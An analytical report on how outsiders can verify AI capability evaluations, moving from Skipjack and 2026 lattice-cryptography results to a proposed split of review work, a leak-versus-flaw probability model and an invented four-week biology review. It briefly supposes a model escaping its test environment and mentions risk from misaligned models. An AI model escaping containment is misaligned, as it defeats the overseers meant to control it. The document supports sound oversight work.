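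The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998, after abandoning Clipper. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had circulated their first observations by the next day (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, 1998). The strongest attack looked for differences between messages that the cipher could never produce. If decrypting with a trial key gives such a difference, that key must be wrong, so an attacker can eliminate wrong keys until the right one is left. Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on 31 of them that takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, compared with 2⁸⁰ possible keys. It also needs billions of messages chosen by the attacker.

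The attack is no use against the full cipher and does not extend to it directly. The reviewers' second conclusion therefore survived, and publication bore out the third, but the margin was thin. Biham and colleagues report that removing three of the 320 simple mixing operations left a version that a personal computer could break in seconds. The public could not have learned how thin the margin was from the phrase "no significant risk". The reviewers had checked for the kind of differential attack known in 1993, and the later one was a new variant.

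Closed review thus did fairly well on the narrow question of the cipher, since the experts gave the right answer and were honest about the limits of their review. Anyone who took their statement about the cipher as assurance about Clipper as a whole was mistaken. An AI developer could invite the same mistake by announcing that experts had found its virology test sound, when nobody outside the company had examined the filters meant to stop users from getting virology help.

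### The lattice results of November 2026

Anthropic was more open about a discovery in encryption in 2026. Several new standards use lattice cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems about regular grids of points, to resist future quantum computers. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of AI-found results, with proofs that a computer can check. One gives a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that, for very large problems, is much faster than any previously known. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, appeared the same day.

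For a fixed number of components k, the attack takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, where n is the size of each component. This grows far more slowly than the exponential time that attacks were thought to need. The attack's advantage comes mainly as n grows, but the main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and increase k to become stronger. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Older attacks need fewer operations and are already infeasible.

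CIRG expects the attack to improve, and recommends that organisations continue moving to the new standards, use the strongest settings they can support and combine different kinds of encryption. Because the papers were public, people whom Anthropic had not chosen could assess them too, and anyone could compare the reasons for their differing advice. Ryan (2026) published an independent explanation, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, for the security firm Trail of Bits on December 1. Ryan saw no practical attack either, but advised organisations planning to adopt the standards to watch for further guidance. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and that organisations should speed up their move to them.

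Readers have none of this for the unpublished discoveries that officials warned about that week, which concern encryption now in use. Anthropic could publish its attack because the attack is impractical.

### Why a proof can be checked and a capability test cannot

The lattice proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The file contains all the evidence, and the checker gives the same result in any country, so a reader does not have to trust Anthropic, its model or the panel.

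Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, explains that a person must still check that the computer proved the right statement. It gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Of about 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. For the lattice papers, Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to a list in Anthropic's files of places where the Lean version differs from the published claims.

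Someone also has to run the code, so some checks are open only to people with a large computer. Xena describes how an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's theorem on a laptop-sized machine ran out of memory, and how Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores. But none of these checks requires Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

To repeat a capability evaluation, an outsider needs the same model, tools and test environment, all of which the developer controls. A transcript of the evaluation shows what the model did on one occasion, if nobody has altered it. Unlike a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step from the file alone, a transcript can't prove that it came from the model the developer named, or that the developer didn't leave out 50 other transcripts.

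A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases because each step follows from the last. The claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen also covers endless cases, but evaluators can test only some of them. Nobody has a precise enough definition of "help", or a good enough theory of how these models work, to deduce the answer for the rest.

A working attack written by a model comes closer to a proof, since anyone with the target software could run it and confirm that it works. But publishing the attack would also give it to attackers.

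Besides the theorems in its lattice work, Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. No proof supports this claim, and Lean cannot check it, because it depends on how hard the model and its operators looked. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar general account of elicitation effort for biology tests.

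## Dividing the review among several groups

No single group has all the skills, security clearances and authority needed to check an evaluation, and most reviewers don't need to see the hazardous material. One solution is to divide the evaluation into questions and give each one to the people best placed to answer it.

### Which group answers which question

The table gives one workable division for a biology evaluation.

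| Question | Government institute | Auditor or embedded evaluator | Academics | Citizens' panel and legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the raw transcripts support the scores? | Reads those that bear on classified threats | Leads, and chooses the sample | A few vetted specialists help | See no transcripts |
| Does the result hold up when someone repeats the test? | Leads, using its own tasks | Reruns some of the developer's tests | Try the method on open-weight models | No part |
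| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Gives a written opinion | Gives a written opinion | Give written opinions | Hear the disagreements in plain language |
| Where should the threshold lie? | Advises on what a test can measure | Checks whether the developer has moved it | Advise on what a test can measure | The panel recommends and the legislature decides |
| Are the redactions justified? | Checks claims of hazard | Reads every removed passage | No part, unless a cut affects their work | A vetted lay member reads the commercial cuts |

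Someone has to combine the groups' answers, and Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole review. At their third assurance level, which is not yet feasible, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Such a body would be worth having much sooner, because reading a few redacted passages requires no new technology.

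Companies already divide access in a similar way during takeovers. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", whose members read confidential records but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

The row on thresholds is the furthest from current practice, since developers now set their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold for novel weapons in terms of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and suggests that a model might replace hundreds of specialists. A citizens' panel could dispute these choices without seeing anything hazardous. It might ask, for example, why a weapon that could kill 100,000 people should fall below the threshold. The policy itself states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide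 which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

### Leaks and missed flaws

Each additional reviewer might find a flaw in the evaluation but might also leak something. A simple model shows how both chances grow with the number of reviewers. Its rates are illustrative, and the real chance of a leak could be much lower, since Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely.

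Suppose each reviewer has a 0.5% chance of leaking hazardous material (p = 0.005) and a 20% chance of finding a given flaw (q = 0.2). If the reviewers are independent, meaning that one person's chance does not depend on what the others do, then for n reviewers:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that at least one reviewer finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Reviewers | At least one leak | Someone finds the flaw |
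|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 89% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 200 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Going from 5 reviewers to 20 adds 32 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and 7 to the chance of a leak. Going from 20 to 200 adds about 1 point to the chance of finding the flaw and 54 to the chance of a leak. At these rates, the eighteenth reviewer is the first to add more to the chance of a leak than to the chance of finding the flaw. Stopping at 17 would be right only if a leak and a missed flaw were equally bad, which depends on what is in the transcripts.

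The 99% estimate is too optimistic, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that half the time, a whole discipline misses the flaw. Ten reviewers from one discipline then have a 0.5 × 89%, or 45%, chance of finding it. Adding more reviewers from that discipline barely helps, because the chance cannot exceed 50%.

Now take five reviewers from each of two disciplines whose blind spots are unrelated. Each group of five finds the flaw with a chance of 0.5 × 67%, or 34%. The chance that at least one group finds it is:

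1 − (1 − 0.34)² ≈ 56%

The leak risk remains 4.9% because there are still ten people. Twenty reviewers from a single discipline would do worse on both counts, with a 49% chance of finding the flaw and a 9.5% chance of a leak. Under this model, it is therefore better to add another discipline than more reviewers from the same one, and there is little reason to show hazardous material to hundreds of people.

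Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives a real example of a specialist's advantage. In the crop disease exercise, specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways, which the AI had not flagged. But the best team of general microbiologists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure, so neighbouring disciplines may share more knowledge than the model assumes.

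The model can also mislead when reviewers discuss the evidence before forming a view, because they are no longer independent and one confident person may persuade the others. OpenAI says outside assessors help protect it against self-confirmation. A panel needs similar protection, so its members should write down their opinions before they meet.

Some flaws are also much harder to find than others. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of finding one, 20 reviewers together have only an 18% chance. Better access or more time would probably help more than extra people. Leaks are not independent either, because a thief who breaks into the server holding the transcripts gets them all, whether 5 or 50 people have accounts.

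The same formula applies to false alarms. If each of 20 reviewers has a 5% chance of objecting to sound evidence, the chance of at least one mistaken objection is 64%. A single objection should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone acts on it.

An AI system can review all the material without adding another person who might leak it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. But Anthropic trained Claude, so Claude may overlook the same problems the company does.

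### A four-week review of a borderline result

An invented case shows how the groups could work together. A legislature, advised by a citizens' panel, has required strict safeguards for any model that completes at least 80% of attempts at a set of long virology tasks. A developer reports 76 successes in 100 attempts and asks the regulator for permission to release its model without those safeguards. The regulator picks seven reviewers from a list of people it has already vetted. The developer may object to any of them but must give a reason.

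| Who | Main job | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| A lead auditor and a virologist from an accredited organisation | Check whether the evidence supports the conclusion | All the evidence, on the developer's premises |
| Two testers from the government institute | Run their own tasks | A version of the model that does not refuse, and the developer's transcripts |
| A university laboratory technician | Judge whether the model's instructions would work | Transcripts, on the developer's premises |
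| A university statistician | Check the scores | Scores and grading records without the hazardous text |
| A vetted lay member | Check the redactions made for commercial reasons | Those passages and the developer's reasons |
| A citizens' panel of 20 | Advise on acceptable risk | Public information and a plain summary |

Only five of these 27 people see hazardous material. At the illustrative rate, the chance of a leak is 2.5%, compared with 13% if all 27 saw it.

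Four weeks is 20 working days. For a recent review, METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and it called its assessment preliminary. Even four weeks would be too short to check the whole company from scratch. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. The review of a particular model can then concentrate on what is new.

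In the first week, the lead auditor draws a random sample of transcripts so that the developer can't choose which ones the reviewers read. The statistician points out that, with only 100 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 83%. The institute's testers start on tasks they wrote months earlier, because they wouldn't have time to design new ones.

In the second week, the technician finds six attempts that the automatic grader marked as failures because the model left out a step that any working laboratory does routinely. Counting all six as successes would raise the score to 82. The virologist would count only two, which would raise it to 78, and thinks the other four would have failed for other reasons. The institute's testers allow the model twice the computing budget and get 41 successes in 50 attempts, which is also 82% but on different tasks.

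In the third week, each of the six specialists writes a signed opinion before reading the others'. Five conclude that the developer has not shown that its model is below the threshold. The virologist dissents, arguing that the best estimate is 78 and that the tasks give the model information a real attacker would have to find. When they meet, they record two separate disagreements:

- **Would the four disputed answers work in a laboratory?** This is a technical question, and an experiment with a harmless substitute might settle it.
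- **How sure must the regulator be that a model is below the threshold?** The law does not specify this, so the panel will advise on it and the regulator will decide.

For each disagreement, the record shows who holds which view, what evidence they rely on and what would change their minds. Reviewers may revise their opinions later, but the originals stay in the record.

The developer reads the draft, corrects a factual error and replies in writing. It refuses to hand over the results from an earlier version of the model and gives no reason. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as in financial auditing, so the lead auditor counts the missing results against the developer's claim.

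In the fourth week, the panel meets for a day. It hears from the lead auditor and the virologist but does not rule on the four answers. It recommends that the developer accept the stricter safeguards when the result is this uncertain. The regulator decides, and would have to explain itself if it rejected the advice. It agrees and permits a release with those safeguards. The developer may come back with a larger test, since 400 attempts would narrow the uncertainty to about four percentage points either side.

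The regulator then publishes the original score, both regraded scores, the institute's result, and the signed opinions, including the dissent. It also publishes the refused request, much as Transluce plans to report what OpenAI refused to give it. Readers can see where the redactions are, what reasons the developer gave, and whether the reviewers accepted them. The decision lapses if the developer changes the model or its tools in a way that could affect the result. The tasks and the six disputed answers remain secret.

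In a country without such a regulator, the developer would make the decision and the reviewers could only publish their opinions. Either way, someone would have to pay for the review. Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months.

### Signs that an arrangement is failing

A review can follow every step and still be a formality. Outsiders should be suspicious if they notice any of the following:

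- The developer alone chooses the reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic (2026) has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help to choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This is an improvement, but the Trust is still part of the company's own governance.
- Nobody ever dissents. One unanimous review is no cause for alarm, but ten in a row on borderline results would be.
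- Nobody independent has seen the redactions, or the developer can remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, rule out redactions made simply for that reason.
- The developer can edit the reviewers' text, and readers cannot see what it changed. Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 before METR signed off on the final version. METR discloses this but does not show the edits.
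- The reviewers never check the developer's statements against raw evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.
- The developer does not respond to what the reviewers find.

A reviewer can sometimes disclose that text was removed without restoring it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between a draft paper and the published version. METR described what it had removed and said its conclusions had not changed. Readers had good reason to want the reference, because it concerned OpenAI's response to a request for clearer threshold criteria.

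The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines how developers responded to findings in 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, but outsiders have no easy way to tell. Governments took binding action in only one case among 211 adverse findings.

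Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A simple remedy would be to require a written answer to each finding by a fixed date. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, publishing which recommendations it had adopted and why.

### When a smaller circle should go first

Some decisions can't wait four weeks. If a model has escaped its test environment, or attackers are already using a flaw that a model found, a few vetted people should act first and a wider group should check their work later. A planned release date is not a good enough reason to postpone the wider group's check.

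Starting with a small group is safest when others can reverse its decision. A regulator can lift a two-week restriction on a model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the full review should come before any open-weight release of a potentially dangerous model. The first group should include at least one person the developer did not choose. It should also announce at the start when the wider review will begin, or the temporary arrangement may become permanent.

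METR assessed Mythos 5.2 quickly at first, then in more depth. METR (2026) recorded its first observations on September 23, based on access through an interface and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. When the summary appeared on November 9, METR referred readers to its newer embedded study for a broader understanding based on much more internal information. Because the same organisation did both assessments, any blind spots it has could have affected both.

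Cotra (2026) gives another reason to involve more people. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and people cannot develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgements. Biology evaluations have better-established tests, but their methods would also benefit from wider discussion. In the invented case, a biosecurity specialist could describe the dispute over the six answers without giving the laboratory steps, so that other evaluators could check whether their own graders make the same mistake.
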